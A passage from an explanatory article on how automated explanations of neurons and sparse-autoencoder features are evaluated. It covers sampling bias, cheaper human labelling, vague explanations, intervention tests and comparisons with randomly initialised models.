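| Correlation, strongest and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% |

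Correlation passed both checks with ordinary sampling but failed the extra labels test when half the inputs were strongly activating and half were random. The formula was the same, so the change in sampling caused the failure. Using only 50 inputs per unit probably contributed, since 25 random inputs will seldom include any of the extra labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. A measure scores 1 if it ranks every correct explanation above every incorrect one. Correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with the restricted sample.

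Tests made entirely of generated inputs have the opposite bias and favour explanations that are too narrow. Suppose a model tests the explanation "dogs" for a neuron by generating sentences about dogs and about other subjects. The test may show that the neuron responds to dogs but not that it also responds to cats, because the other sentences might not mention cats. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by also searching real text for anything that activated the neuron.

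A measure can pass both checks and still need too many human labels to be practical. If a feature is active in one sentence in 10,000, people would have to label a very large random sample to estimate a correlation. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used importance sampling to choose which images to show human raters. A model that takes little compute first estimated how well each image fitted the explanation. The method then favoured images for which this estimate and the neuron's activation were both far from their averages. It needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

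The raters were also wrong about 13 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of images fit an explanation and two of three raters say an image fits, a majority vote counts it as a match. By Bayes' rule, however, the probability that it fits is only about 6 percent, because mistakes are much more common than true matches. If all three raters say it fits, the probability is about 75 percent. Using these probabilities instead of votes reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

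The two methods together cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720. But the researchers tested them with real raters on only five neurons, chosen for their clear meanings, and all the neurons came from image models. The savings could be smaller for language models, because a cheap model may be worse at estimating whether a passage fits a subtle explanation.

### Problems that better test inputs would not solve

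Some explanations are too vague to test properly. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which does not make clear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30 percent of the explanations Bills and colleagues generated contain "related to". Two testers could choose different inputs for such an explanation and both be right, and more inputs would not settle what it means.

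An explanation may also predict a neuron's activation correctly even if the model doesn't use the neuron. Huang and colleagues tested for this by changing activations. Suppose researchers give a model the text "The year after 2023 is" and replace one neuron's activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from that neuron, it should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

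They did this for groups of neurons that GPT-4 had explained as representing numbers, verbs, places or times. On most tasks, changing the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones. Changing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept had a much larger effect. So the layer contained the relevant information, but the explanation scores did not identify where. Testing each explanation on more sentences could improve the choice of neurons, but only an intervention can establish that the model uses them.

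A flexible scoring method can make a poor explanation look good. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a simple predictor to judge from the activations of several neurons whether an input fitted an explanation. They compared neurons that GPT-4 had explained in similar terms with neurons chosen at random. With one neuron and no trained predictor, F1 was 0.56 for the explained neurons and zero for the random ones. With 16 neurons and a trained predictor, F1 was 0.73 for the explained neurons and 0.69 for the random ones. The score of 0.73 is therefore weak evidence for the explanations, because random neurons scored nearly as high.

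Explanations of a trained model also need to be compared with explanations of a random one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared trained language models with versions that had random parameters and so had learned nothing from text. They trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of model and had a language model explain the features. The explanations often earned similar scores for both.

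This result can arise because a random network still passes on information about which token it is reading, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "stop". The explanation "stop" is then correct, and adding test sentences about bus stops would only confirm it. A high score is good evidence that the explanation describes when the feature is active, but not that the model learned the feature in training or uses it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from random models and separately measuring how abstract the features are.
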